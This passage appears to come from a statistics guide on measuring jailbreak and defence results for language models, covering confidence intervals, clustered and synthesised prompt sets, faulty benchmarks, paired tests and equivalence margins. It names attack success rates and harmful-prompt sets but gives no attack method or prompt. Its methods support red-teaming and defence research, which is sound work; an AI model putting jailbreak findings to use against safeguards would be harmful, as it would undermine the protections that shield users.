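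The equation above also assumes that a question hard for one language model is hard for all of them. This would be false if one safeguard blocked requests about weapons but missed requests about fraud, and another did the reverse. The GLMM would then need a term for each combination of model and type of request.

A generalized linear mixed model (GLMM) that assumes normally distributed prompt difficulties places most prompts near the middle, but an attack may always succeed on some prompts and never on others. The model's estimate of the population average can then be wrong. NIST notes that GLMMs offer some ways to check their assumptions, which a plain average does not. But a plain average of per-prompt results needs far fewer assumptions, so it is sensible to report both. A large gap between them suggests that the GLMM's assumptions may not hold.

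Adding terms to a model does not always help, because there may not be enough data to estimate them. When Hardy and colleagues relaxed one constraint in a related model, the share of variance linked to the leaderboard's contributors rose from about 9% to 12%. But the fit was singular, a sign that the data were insufficient to estimate all the parameters, so they kept the simpler version for their main result.

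### HiBayES

AISI's *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) proposes a Bayesian version of the same idea. It arranges results in levels: repeated runs within items, items within subdomains such as one coding benchmark, and subdomains within domains such as coding or reasoning. Its models use partial pooling, which pulls the estimate for each group towards the average of related groups. Estimates for groups with little data move the most. The aim is to get stable estimates even from fewer than 20 results per evaluation. Such small samples are common when a single attempt by an AI agent can cost hundreds of dollars.

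In the first example from Luettgau and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 1,257 coding items and 6,768 reasoning items. Using HiBayES, they estimated a success rate of 47% on coding (95% interval 44% to 49%) and 84% on reasoning (95% interval 83% to 85%). They call the ordinary standard errors misleading, observing that they are much narrower than these intervals. Most of that gap arises because a bar of one standard error is only about a 68% interval, not a 95% one. The ordinary 95% interval for coding would be 44% to 50%, almost the same as theirs.

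The methods differ more on the overall score. A plain average over all items is about 78%, because most items test reasoning, the higher-scoring domain, while HiBayES puts the overall score midway between the two domains' scores. Luettgau and colleagues call the plain average an overestimate, but the two scores measure different things, since the plain average weights every item equally and HiBayES weights every domain equally.

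Two domains also provide little information about how much domains vary in general, so the interval for the overall score depends heavily on the prior. Under the prior in this example, the expected difference between domains is roughly 0.1 on the logit scale, but coding and reasoning differ by about 1.8. Anyone using HiBayES should rerun the analysis with a wider prior and report whether the interval changes.

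Luettgau and colleagues tested four models on GAIA, a benchmark of 165 tasks for AI agents, with ten repeats per task and model. The tests covered several levels of reasoning effort and produced 11,650 results. On most tasks the agents either always passed or always failed, so ten repeats gave little more information than one.

They compared two versions of their model that differed only in how they handled repeated runs. The binomial version treated the runs as independent after accounting for factors such as difficulty and reasoning effort. The beta-binomial version let each task have its own success rate, including rates near 0 or 100%. It predicted the results better, and they recommend it for agent evaluations. The comparison did not test whether either version's intervals have the right coverage.

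### Which randomness does an interval cover?

Prompts and sampled replies are only two of the things that could have turned out differently. A study can estimate the variation from a source only if it repeats that source:

| Source of randomness | What could have been different | What the study must repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | The requests in the test | Test more independent requests |
| Sampling | The reply to an identical prompt | Run each prompt several times |
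| Judge reruns | The label on an identical reply | Label the same replies more than once |
| Training seeds | The model that a training method produces | Train several models from different random starts |
| Agent environment | The websites, files, tools and delays that an agent meets | Set up several separate environments |

A paper can hold a source of variation fixed if it limits its claim to that fixed case. A paper about one released model doesn't need to retrain it, but a paper that proposes a new way to train models to resist attacks needs several training runs, because its claim is about the method.

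Suppose the 1,000 attempts in the first example tested a newly trained defence, and that retraining with another random seed would shift the true success rate by a standard deviation of 3 points. The same observed rate of 50% then has three possible margins of error:

- 2 points either side, for this trained model on these 100 prompts
- 8 points either side, for this trained model on similar prompts
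- 10 points either side, for the training method on similar prompts

Adding prompts does not reduce the uncertainty that comes from having only one training run. Even with a million prompts, the standard error for the method would stay at 3 points. The same limit applies to an agent tested in a single environment.

A confidence interval can account for a model judge's randomness even if the judge labels each reply only once. If the judge might label the same reply differently on another try, that inconsistency adds to the variation between runs, and so to the standard error. Relabelling the same replies shows how much of the variation comes from the judge, but it does not reveal errors that the judge makes every time.

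Readers therefore can't interpret "50% ± 2" on its own. Under the author checklist in *Learning the Error Patterns of Language Models* (2026), researchers should state which "factors of variability" their error bars capture and how they calculated the bars. This sentence is enough for the second margin above: "The 95% interval covers the choice of prompts and the sampling of replies (100 independent prompts, ten runs each, clustered by prompt), for one trained model and one labelling pass by the judge."

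## What changes when test prompts are few or written by a model?

A set of 100 or 200 prompts can give a usable estimate of an overall success rate. Researchers often also use such a set to estimate rates for separate categories or to rank several models, but it is usually too small for either. A language model can easily write more prompts, but these add less information than the same number of independently written prompts, and they may not resemble what people would ask. Some prompts, whether written by a person or a model, may also fail to test what they are supposed to, and confidence intervals don't account for that error.

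### Ten prompts per category

Chouldechova and colleagues examine a large comparison of jailbreaks by Chu and colleagues, which used 160 harmful prompts, ten for each of 16 categories such as adult content and political activities. If an attack succeeds on 8 of the 10 prompts in a category, the Wilson interval for its success rate is 49% to 94%. With 5 successes, it is 24% to 76%. Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of 0.35 for the difference, so 8 successes against 5 is weak evidence that the two categories differ.

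A table of 16 such rates will show large differences between categories even when the true rates are equal. Suppose the true success rate is 50% in every category. In about 59% of studies, at least one category would reach 80% or more by chance. Across all studies, the highest and lowest categories would differ by 54 points on average. A paper that singles out the worst category is therefore likely to be reporting noise, unless the gap is much larger than 54 points or appears again on new prompts.

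Capability benchmarks have the same problem. Bowyer and colleagues note that FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, had around 300 problems in 23 categories, some with fewer than three problems. A model that solves both problems in a category of two gets an interval of 34% to 100%. Estimating a rate near 50% to within 10 points takes about 96 prompts per category, or more than 1,500 for 16 categories. Researchers who can't use that many prompts can report the counts and limit their claims to the overall rate, or use partial pooling, as HiBayES does.

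More prompts would not make the categories comparable, though. Chouldechova and colleagues note that nobody calibrates the difficulty of prompts across categories, so the hate speech prompts may be much harder for a model than the adult content ones. They accept such comparisons when the prompts in each category represent what users ask. A difference then shows that the model misbehaves more often in one category in use, but not that it is inherently more vulnerable there.

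### Rankings on small sets

Researchers can test a ranking by subsampling, which means repeatedly drawing a smaller set of items from a benchmark, ranking the models again and counting how often the order stays the same. *PubTables-v2* (2025), a dataset for testing how well models extract tables from documents, did this with 1,000 subsamples at each of several sizes. With 63 items, about 90% of all pairs of models kept their order, but many of those pairs were far apart in the ranking. Among pairs of adjacent models, 67% kept their order, compared with 50% by chance, and the complete ranking stayed the same in fewer than 1% of subsamples. Even with 4,000 items, the complete ranking stayed the same in only 33% of subsamples.

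*Knowledge Index of Noah's Ark* (2026) reports a more favourable result for a benchmark of 899 questions. It measures agreement between rankings with Kendall's tau, the share of model pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order. In subsamples of half the questions, the average tau for the top ten models was 0.89, so about two or three of the 45 pairs changed order. The leading model stayed first in 94% of these subsamples. With 90% of the questions, tau rose to 0.97 and the leader always stayed first.

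The half-size result is the more informative of the two. If item scores have variance σ², a subsample of m items drawn without replacement from n differs from the full-set score with a variance of about

σ²(1/m − 1/n)

When m is half of n, this equals σ²/n, which is also the variance of the full-set score around the score for the whole population of items. Half-size subsamples therefore show roughly how unstable the full ranking is. Subsamples of 90% share so many items with the full set that their scores scatter only a third as much. According to the paper, its 899 questions cannot separate models less than about 2 points apart.

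The gap between models' scores matters as much as the number of test items. *XREPOTEST* (2026), which tests how well 14 models write unit tests for software, compared the top two models in 25 combinations of programming language and test condition. Their 95% intervals overlapped in 15 of these, though overlap does not rule out a real difference. *PolyRoute* (2026), a multilingual benchmark with 13 systems, could separate 55 of its 78 pairs, and one pair that it could not separate differed by 4.7 points. *MolP2SBench* (2026), a chemistry benchmark, reports a stable order for seven models even on small subsets. It averages each score over eleven kinds of input and sensibly samples whole families of related items.

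Papers that call a ranking "stable" should report the number behind the label. *Benchmark^2* (2026) calls stability high when the average tau between resampled rankings exceeds 0.7. A tau of 0.7 means that two rankings order 15% of pairs differently, or about 7 of the 45 pairs among ten models. In a paper that ranks attacks, grouping the attacks that the data cannot separate is more honest than numbering them from 1 to 10.

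### Five hundred prompts from 25 seeds

A synthesised test set usually starts from seeds, which are examples, topics or documents that a model (the generator) turns into many prompts. Suppose the generator writes 20 variants of each of 25 harmful requests, producing 500 prompts in 25 clusters. With an intraclass correlation of 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.3 = 6.7, so the effective sample size is 500/6.7, or about 75.

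If the attack succeeds on 400 of the 500, the Wilson interval for independent prompts is 76.3% to 83.3%. With the effective sample size it is 69.6% to 87.5%, about two and a half times as wide. Generating more variants hardly helps:

| Seeds | Prompts per seed | Total prompts | Design effect | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 4 | 100 | 1.9 | 53 |
| 25 | 20 | 500 | 6.7 | 75 |
| 25 | 200 | 5,000 | 60.7 | 82 |
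| 100 | 5 | 500 | 2.2 | 227 |
| 500 | 1 | 500 | 1.0 | 500 |

When variants of the same seed prompt have a correlation of 0.3, 25 seeds can't give an effective sample size above 25/0.3, or about 83 independent prompts, however many variants are added. With only 25 clusters, even a confidence interval corrected for clustering is rough.

Questions in published test sets sometimes share source documents. *Can we Evaluate RAGs with Synthetic Data?* (van Elburg, van der Putten and Marx, 2025) used OpenAI's GPT-4o to write 100 questions for each of four document collections. For three of the collections, the questions came from 20 documents, five from each. If answers to questions on the same document had a correlation of 0.3, those 100 questions would provide about as much information as 45 independent ones.

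Clustering by seed doesn't account for the generator, which all 500 prompts share. In *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) had three models write texts for a translation test and measured how many character sequences the texts had in common. Texts by the same model on different topics resembled each other more than they resembled the other models' texts, even though the instructions asked for variety. A study with one generator can't estimate how much the result would change with another.

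The interval for a rate measured on synthesised prompts applies only to prompts that the same generator would write from similar seeds and instructions. Finding out whether the rate also holds for what users or attackers ask requires comparing the synthesised prompts with ones that people wrote.

### Model-written against human-written tests

Gill, Ravichander and Marasović (2025) made the most direct comparison in *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?*. They used GPT-4-Turbo to write new versions of two human-written reading tests: CondaQA, on the meaning of negated statements, and DROP, on reasoning with quantities. They kept a generated item only if one of them judged it valid and at least two of three annotators agreed on its answer. Then they ran five models on both versions. The CondaQA scores below are percentages of correct answers, and the DROP scores measure word overlap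 with the correct answer.

| Model | CondaQA, human | CondaQA, generated | DROP, human | DROP, generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 81.0 | 81.4 | 50.5 | 74.6 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 76.7 | 79.7 | 59.3 | 81.8 |
| o3-mini | 72.4 | 83.1 | 74.3 | 90.9 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 70.7 | 76.3 | 57.9 | 75.8 |
| GPT-4o | 69.8 | 84.1 | 61.7 | 84.8 |

All five models scored higher on the generated versions of both DROP and CondaQA, by 17 to 24 points on DROP. The models' order stayed the same on DROP, but on CondaQA GPT-4o went from last to first and six of the ten pairs of models swapped order. Small samples may explain part of the reordering. On a stricter CondaQA measure, which requires correct answers about all four versions of a passage, the percentages are consistent with only 43 human-written and 44 generated groups of questions. The higher scores are harder to attribute to chance, since they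 appear in all ten comparisons. NLP researchers who saw both kinds of items side by side often preferred the generated ones, which followed the guidelines more closely.

van Elburg and colleagues compared rankings of question-answering systems that look up documents before they reply. With the language model fixed and only the search settings changed, human-written and model-written questions gave similar rankings on most measures. The average tau was between 0.67 and 0.84 on measures that compare an answer's wording or meaning with a reference answer. When they changed the language model instead, the rankings often disagreed and were sometimes reversed. There were only four systems in the first experiment and five in the second, so a tau of 0.67 in the first means that one pair out of six swapped. Again the model-written questions were easier. They were also more specific on three of the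 four collections, where the human questions were often general or vague.

Other results are more favourable. In *Grounding Generative Evaluations of Language Models in Unsupervised Document Corpora*, Majurski and Matuszek (2025) had several models write questions about passages from 12 existing datasets. They found a rank correlation of 0.91 with the human-written questions on the same passages, and a correlation of 0.74 between the actual accuracies. But for nearly all the datasets, a language model had first reworded the human questions and written their wrong answer options, which may have made the two sets more alike. *LLM-Powered Benchmark Factory* (2025) reports a rank correlation of 0.966 for its benchmark-generating tool, BenchMaker. *Silencer* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested BenchMaker and another generation method with seven generators, and found an average correlation of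 only 0.655 between scores on the generated and human benchmarks.

The five studies offer little evidence for attack papers. They all concern questions with correct answers, and none compares harmful prompts written by a model with those written by people. We therefore can't assume that attack prompts written by a model are also consistently "easier". A generator with safety training may write milder requests than a real attacker would, which would raise the attack success rate, or it may write requests so explicit that the target refuses them more often.

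### When generator, target and judge are related

A model can also do well on a test because it, or a closely related model, wrote the test. Yuan and colleagues measured this effect by dividing each model's accuracy by the average accuracy of a group of reference models, once on a benchmark the model had written and once on a human-written one. The ratio was higher on the model's own benchmark, by an average of 0.103 in mathematics and 0.058 in language understanding. If the reference models averaged 60% accuracy, a gap of 0.103 would equal about 6 percentage points.

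Most of a model's advantage on tests it wrote itself came from wrong answer keys. A model that makes a mistake when writing the key tends to repeat it when taking the test, so the mistake is marked correct. Yuan and colleagues attribute 67% of the bias in mathematics to wrong keys, 18% to the choice of subjects and 15% to style. These shares are approximate because another model replaced human annotators in parts of the analysis.

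Attack prompts have no answer key, so a judge decides what counts as success. Xu and colleagues used translation to measure how much a model favors itself when it both writes the test and judges the results. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 each write 200 texts per language pair, and all three models translated every text. When an independent metric scored the translations, each model placed slightly higher on its own test set than on the other two models' sets, by 0.09 to 0.24 rank positions out of three. When the model that wrote the texts also judged the translations, this advantage grew to between 0.26 and 0.55 positions, and each model ranked itself first.

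These translations involved languages with little training text, such as Bemba and Aymara, where the models' writing was repetitive. In widely used languages the models translated almost perfectly and the bias was hard to measure, so the effect may differ in size for English prompts. A high score from a related judge does not prove favouritism. *Play Favorites* (2025) warns that a judge may rate its own outputs higher because they really are better, and that only human ratings of quality can distinguish this from bias. The simplest precaution is to take the generator, target and judge from different model families, and to name all three in the paper.

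### Faulty items

Human-written prompts can also be poor tests. Chu and colleagues reported attack success rates above 80% on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for their ten "political activities" prompts. Chouldechova and colleagues later checked each of these prompts against the OpenAI usage policy probably in force at the time. Complying with one prompt would clearly have broken the policy, while seven prompts were borderline and two were harmless. Many of the prompts asked whether the model could do something the policy forbids, rather than asking the model to do it. In the example outputs that Chu and colleagues published, Llama 3 refused the one prompt that was a clear violation.

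A Wilson interval for 8 successes on these ten prompts would still run from 49% to 94%, because the formula doesn't account for whether a prompt was harmful. Counting only the clear violation leaves a sample of one. Another reader might judge the borderline cases differently, and the interval doesn't include that uncertainty.

Two audits in 2026 found faults on a similar scale in prominent capability benchmarks. In February, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) recommended that researchers switch to SWE-bench Pro, a set of tasks from real software projects. A few months later, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the SWE-bench Pro tasks were broken, and the company withdrew its recommendation. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*,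 the faulty tasks were too strict, too vague or misleading. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* describes a separate audit of the whole set, which put the share of unsolvable tasks at 15% to 24%. The two figures can both be right, since a broken task may still be solvable, but an audit's result also depends on its definitions.

If the tests for 30% of a set of 1,000 tasks reject every correct solution, a model that solves 80% of the other tasks scores 56%, with a confidence interval of 53% to 59%. Faulty tests may also lower some models' scores more than others'. Some tests required the exact class names that the original programmers used, which favours a model that has memorised the original code.

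FrontierMath had errors too, although expert mathematicians had written and vetted its problems. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The corrected version followed in June, and Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) puts the share of problems with errors at 42%. The reference site systems-analysis.ru lists 135 corrected and 12 removed problems out of 350. Scores rose after the correction while rankings stayed broadly similar, according to backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, which reposts Epoch AI's announcements. Errors in other benchmarks could change the rankings too. An attack success rate is usually a claim about the level of a score, so errors can make it wrong even if the rankings don't change.

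### Dropping prompts that are hard to judge

Removing prompts because their replies are hard to label can make a set of harmful prompts less representative of its intended population, whereas removing harmless prompts makes it more representative. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), a study of unreliable model judges, offers a set called ReliableBench that keeps only the harmful behaviours that judges label more consistently. The paper also notes that the difficulty of judging varies with the subject, and that subtle propaganda may be much harder to recognise than explicit violence. Keeping only the easy cases may therefore remove most of the prompts on some subjects and few on others.

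Suppose 60 of 100 prompts are easy to judge and the attack truly succeeds on 24 of them, or 40%. The other 40 are hard to judge and the attack succeeds on 32, or 80%. The rate for all 100 prompts is 56%, but a paper that drops the hard ones reports 40%. That figure may accurately measure how often the attack succeeds on requests whose replies are easy to judge, rather than on the full set. Without any labels for the 40 dropped prompts, the researchers know only that the rate for the full set lies between 24% and 64%.

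ReliableBench is still useful for comparing judges or for cheap repeated testing. A paper that uses a filtered set should say how many prompts the filter removed from each category and limit its claim to the prompts that remain. If the claim concerns harmful requests in general, humans should label the replies to the hard prompts. When the aim is only to save money, it is better to cut the set at random, which widens the interval but doesn't change the estimand. *A Coin Flip for Safety*, for example, randomly drew 100 of the 400 requests in HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests.

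### Checks before and after the run

Researchers should first remove duplicate prompts, before they see any results, so that the results cannot influence which prompts they keep. They should remove exact copies, near-copies and generated prompts that merely repeat a seed. Xu and colleagues found that selecting more varied texts partly reduced the bias towards the generator. The remaining prompts are still related through their seeds, so researchers should label each prompt with its seed and generator, and cluster the analysis by seed. Using several generators also helps. When Yuan and colleagues combined benchmarks from several models and had the models correct one another's questions and answer keys, the average correlation with human benchmarks rose from 0.655 to 0.833.

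People should then review a random sample of the prompts for validity. If they find 5 invalid prompts in a random 50, the Wilson interval for the whole set is 4% to 21%. Even a sample of 50 with no invalid prompts is compatible with 7% invalid prompts overall, or 35 in a set of 500. Gill and colleagues' final instructions for DROP produced 16 valid questions out of 16 in a pilot, but only 88.7% were valid in a larger sample. The interval for 16 out of 16 starts at 81%, so the pilot result was consistent with that lower rate. Two reviewers are better than one because people disagree about validity. One of the researchers accepted 77% of a batch of generated CondaQA questions, while outside experts accepted 65%.

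The last check is to compare the results with those from prompts that people wrote independently of the generator. Suppose an attack succeeds on 80% of a synthesised set with an effective sample size of 75, and on 60% of 100 independent human-written prompts. The difference is 20 points, with a margin of error of about 13 points either way, so a comparison set of this size will reveal only large gaps. In the study by van Elburg and colleagues, the two kinds of test set agreed on search settings but not on the choice of language model. Researchers should therefore run the human-written prompts on the same models and attacks that their paper ranks.

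## How should two models, attacks or defences be compared?

Most claims in attack papers compare two success rates: a new attack with an old one, one model with another, or the same model with and without a defence. Such a claim needs an interval on the difference between the rates, which separate intervals around each rate can't replace. Arawjo notes that looking at overlapping error bars does not establish whether the best-scoring option is really the best.

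Suppose researchers test two attacks on separate sets of prompts, and the two success rates have the same standard error. Their 95% intervals stop overlapping only when the rates are more than 3.92 (2 × 1.96) standard errors apart. But the standard error of the difference is only √2 times that of a single rate, so the 95% interval on the difference excludes zero once the gap exceeds 2.77 (1.96 × √2) standard errors. Intervals that don't overlap therefore point to a real difference, but overlapping intervals don't rule one out, especially when both attacks used the same prompts.

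### A comparison on 100 shared prompts

Suppose two attacks, A and B, each make one attempt on the same 100 prompts:

| | B succeeds | B fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A succeeds | 48 | 12 | 60 |
| A fails | 2 | 38 | 40 |
| Total | 50 | 50 | 100 |

A succeeds on 60% of the prompts and B on 50%, a difference of 10 points. The Wilson intervals are 50% to 69% for A and 40% to 60% for B, so they overlap by more than 9 points.

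An unpaired analysis uses only the totals. It treats the two rates as independent and adds their variances:

SE = √(0.6 × 0.4/100 + 0.5 × 0.5/100) = √0.0049 = 0.070

The 95% interval on the difference is 10 ± 1.96 × 7.0 points, or about −4 to 24. On this analysis, the attacks might be equally good.

A paired analysis looks at the difference on each prompt. That difference is +1 on the 12 prompts where only A succeeds, −1 on the 2 where only B does, and 0 on the other 86. With b for the 12, c for the 2 and n for the number of prompts, the standard error is

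SE = √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n = √(14 − 1)/100 = 0.036

The interval is now 10 ± 7.1 points, or about 3 to 17, which excludes zero.

The paired interval is narrower because some prompts are hard for both attacks and others are easy for both. This shared difficulty adds scatter to each rate but cancels out of the difference. Miller expresses this through r, the correlation between the two sets of scores:

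SE² = SE_A² + SE_B² − 2r × SE_A × SE_B

In the example r is 0.73, so the last term removes almost three quarters of the variance, and the paired standard error is 52% of the unpaired one. The gain depends on the data. *Disentangling Linguistic Relatedness from Task Alignment in Cross-Lingual Transfer* (2026) used 100 shared questions to compare models before and after extra training, and its paired standard errors were between 18% and 91% of the unpaired ones. A negative correlation would make the paired interval wider than the unpaired one, but that is unlikely when both attacks are tested on the same requests.

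Miller calls this a "free" reduction in variance and recommends that papers report the difference, its standard error, its interval and the correlation. If the prompts come in clusters, the clustered formula applies to the per-prompt differences.

### McNemar's test

McNemar's test gives a p-value for the same table. It uses only the discordant prompts, those on which exactly one attack succeeds. If the attacks were equally good, each of the 14 discordant prompts would be as likely to favour A as B, like 14 tosses of a fair coin. The exact two-sided p-value is the probability of a split at least as uneven as 12 to 2:

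p = 2 × (1 + 14 + 91)/2¹⁴ = 212/16,384 = 0.013

The three numbers in brackets count the ways in which 0, 1 or 2 of the 14 prompts could favour B. *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) uses an approximate version of the test, which compares (|b − c| − 1)²/(b + c) with a chi-square distribution. Here the statistic is 81/14, or 5.8, and p is 0.016.

A result like this can depend on very few prompts, as *Decision and System One models in rheumatology* (2026) warns about its own comparisons. If three of A's 12 lone successes were failures that a judge had mislabelled, the split would be 9 to 2 and p would rise to 0.065.

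The test also assumes that the prompts are independent. *MameLoshnLM* (2026), which introduces a Yiddish language model, applies it to individual tokens, but results for tokens from the same sentence may well be correlated.

### Methods for small sets

The paired interval above uses the normal approximation and, much like the single-rate version, fails in small samples. *Confidence intervals for Paired Proportions in SAS*, a programming guide, notes that its coverage is below the stated level. The interval also has zero width if two attacks have the same outcome on every prompt.

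Bonett and Price (2012), in *Adjusted Wald Confidence Interval for a Difference of Binomial Proportions*, proposed a simple repair, which is to add one to each discordant count and two to the number of prompts before applying the same formula. In the example, b becomes 13, c becomes 3 and n becomes 102, which gives an interval of 2.4 to 17.3 points. Two attacks with identical outcomes on 100 prompts get an interval of −2.7 to 2.7 points.

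Arawjo compared such methods on simulated pairs of pass-or-fail results, some of them deliberately lopsided:

| Method | Coverage, 15 items | Coverage, 100 items | Worst case | Average width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap | 62.9% | 88.6% | 1.0% | 18.6 points |
| May-Johnson, adjusted | 97.4% | 95.5% | 80.0% | 21.4 points |
| Bonett-Price | 99.2% | 96.7% | 91.7% | 26.1 points |
| Bayesian, paired | 98.6% | 95.7% | 89.0% | 26.7 points |
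| Bayesian, unpaired | 99.3% | 98.7% | 90.7% | 31.2 points |

Arawjo recommends the Bonett-Price interval over the narrower May-Johnson interval because of May-Johnson's worst-case performance. The bootstrap did better on real benchmark results, with 83.0% coverage at 15 items and 95.5% at 100, but it is still a poor choice for a small set. The Python library *evalci* reports a bootstrap interval with every paired test, so users with few prompts would do better with a different interval.

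The paired Bayesian method comes from Bowyer and colleagues, who found that it had good coverage in small samples where normal and bootstrap intervals did not. Arawjo's evidence against it is weaker than the recommendation suggests. The gap in worst-case coverage is under 3 percentage points, and each simulated setting had only 300 repetitions, so part of that gap could be noise.

Arawjo also states that the Bayesian method deteriorates beyond about 125 items, citing a figure in a separate supplement. The appendix tables can't confirm this because they stop at 100 items, where the method's coverage was still 95.7% in simulations and 96.2% on real results. One warning sign in the appendix is that the false-positive rate of a Bayesian test for binary data, possibly based on the same model, rose from 2.1% with 20 items to 9.4% with 100.

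The way the method works could explain a decline on larger sets. Like the Bayesian model for clusters, it relies on weighted candidates, here 10,000 draws from the prior. As the number of prompts grows, fewer candidates fit the data, and eventually the interval depends on a handful of them. If this causes the decline, more draws would help. For sets of 125 prompts or more, using Bonett-Price avoids this possible problem.

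For a p-value, Arawjo recommends the mid-p version of McNemar's test, which counts only half the probability of the observed split. In the example, it gives 0.007, compared with 0.013 from the exact test. The exact test is very cautious. On simulated data with no real difference, it gave false positives 1.0% of the time and mid-p did so 1.9% of the time, when 5% was allowed. Mid-p also detected 33% of real differences, compared with 28% for the exact test.

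### When only the totals are available

Readers can't do a paired analysis if they know only that attack A succeeded on 60 of 100 shared prompts and attack B on 50. The prompts on which only one attack succeeded could number as few as 10 for A and 0 for B (p = 0.002), or as many as 50 for A and 40 for B (p = 0.34). The usual fallback is the unpaired interval, which is also the right choice when the attacks used different prompts. For small samples, Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Bayesian version, which draws many values from each rate's Beta distribution and takes the middle 95% of the differences.

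Researchers sometimes don't keep the links between results that paired tests need. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) had 5,000 results per condition but did not link them across conditions, so it could not use paired tests and calls its equivalence claim "suggestive". Publishing one row per prompt, with an identifier and the outcome of each attack, preserves these links without extra runs.

### How many prompts does a comparison need?

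The power of a study is its probability of finding a statistically significant difference when a difference of a given size exists. For 80% power at the usual 5% significance level, the number of prompts is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × V/δ²

where δ is the difference to detect and V is the variance of the difference per prompt. The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the power.

Detecting a difference between 60% and 50% takes about 385 prompts per attack when the attacks are run on separate prompts, since V = 0.24 + 0.25 = 0.49 and n = 7.85 × 0.49/0.01. When the attacks share prompts, V is the discordant share minus δ². At the 14% discordance in the example, V = 0.14 − 0.01 = 0.13, and n is about 100.

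| Discordant prompts | Shared prompts needed to detect 10 points |
|---|---|
| 10% | 71 |
| 14% | 102 |
| 20% | 149 |
| 30% | 228 |
| 50% | 385 |

If the two attacks' outcomes were unrelated, half the prompts would be discordant, and the only benefit of pairing would be not needing a second set of prompts. Researchers can estimate the proportion of discordant prompts from a pilot.

The formula is an approximation. With 100 shared prompts and the discordance in the example, the exact McNemar test has about 73% power, and the mid-p version has about 80%.

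Repeated runs can also raise power, because some discordance comes from randomness in the replies rather than from a difference between attacks. In a retest reported in *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (2026), Anthropic's Opus 5 scored 9 out of 18 on one group of problems the first time and 8 the second, but gave the same verdict both times on only 11. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) analysed millions of answers and found that in paired comparisons this randomness usually exceeds the variation from the choice of questions. Averaging several runs per prompt therefore helps more with a comparison than with a single rate. In one of Miller's examples, with 198 questions, going from one run to ten cuts the smallest difference detectable with 80% power from 13.2 points to 7.5.

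Miller also suggests that new benchmarks should have at least 1,000 questions, based on a calculation in which 969 questions are enough to detect a difference of 3 points. That calculation assumes no randomness in the answers. With one sampled answer per question and the amount of randomness in his 198-question example, the same formula gives almost 3,900 questions.

### What an underpowered study can say

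Suppose researchers compare the same two attacks on only 30 shared prompts. On average about four prompts will be discordant, but the exact test can't reach p < 0.05 with fewer than six, even if all of them favour A. About three quarters of such studies would have fewer than six and so could not find a significant difference. The overall power is about 9%.

The few studies of this size that do find a significant difference will exaggerate it. Significance requires a split of at least 6 to 0, which on 30 prompts is a difference of 20 points, twice the true difference. Journals and conferences that prefer significant results will therefore publish mostly inflated differences from such studies.

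A small study can rule out large differences. If attack A alone succeeds on 4 of the 30 prompts and B alone on 1, the Bonett-Price interval runs from about −7 to 25 points. A is therefore probably not 40 points better than B, but the results don't show that A is better or that the attacks are equally effective.

### "No significant difference" and equivalence

Papers on defences often claim that a defence blocks attacks without making the model less useful, and support the claim about usefulness with a non-significant test on ordinary requests. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) explains the mistake in a similar claim, that a compressed model is as good as the original: "with a small enough evaluation, nothing is detectable." A researcher who wanted to find no loss of usefulness would only have to test a small number of requests.

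To support a claim that a defence preserves usefulness, researchers must set a margin before seeing the data. The margin is the largest loss of usefulness that would not matter in practice. The defence is non-inferior if the whole interval for the change in usefulness lies above minus the margin, and equivalent if the whole interval also lies below plus the margin.

Suppose a model gives useful answers to 360 of 400 ordinary requests without a defence and to 358 with it. Nine requests get a useful answer only without the defence, and 7 only with it. McNemar's test gives p = 0.80. The change is −0.5 points with a standard error of 1.0, so the 95% interval runs from about −2.5 to 1.5. If the largest acceptable loss is 2 points, the study has not shown that the defence is harmless, despite the high p-value, because the interval includes larger losses. The same interval would meet a margin of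 3 points, so the conclusion is weak if the margin was chosen after seeing the results.

Significance and equivalence are separate questions, as these intervals show for a margin of 2 points:

| Interval on the change in usefulness | Significant change? | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| −1.2 to 0.8 | No | Equivalent |
| −1.8 to −0.4 | Yes | A real loss, but within the margin |
| −2.5 to 1.5 | No | Undecided |
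| −6.0 to −3.0 | Yes | A loss larger than the margin |

*Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) usefully labels results like the third row "no difference detected" and never treats them as showing equivalence.

Showing that a defence's loss falls within a narrow margin takes many requests. If the true loss is zero and 4% of requests are discordant, 80% power for a 2-point margin requires 7.85 × 0.04/0.02², or about 785 requests. If the true loss is 1 point, it requires about 3,100. Even identical outcomes on 100 requests are not enough, since the Bonett-Price interval of −2.7 to 2.7 points extends beyond the margin.

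*Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) applied this approach to safety benchmarks, testing whether scores change when a model works inside a scaffold, the software that organises its steps. It set a margin of 2 points as the smallest difference that could plausibly affect a decision to deploy a model. Only 4 of 12 comparisons met this margin. The overall effect of one scaffold, ReAct, was statistically significant but within the margin, as in the second row of the table.

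That paper used 90% intervals, which correspond to the standard procedure of two one-sided tests at the 5% level. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) recommends the stricter 95% interval and advises basing the margin on a practical requirement instead of a round number. The margin in *The Deterministic Horizon* was 5 points, the same as the smallest effect the test was meant to rule out, so an effect of about that size could have been counted as equivalence.

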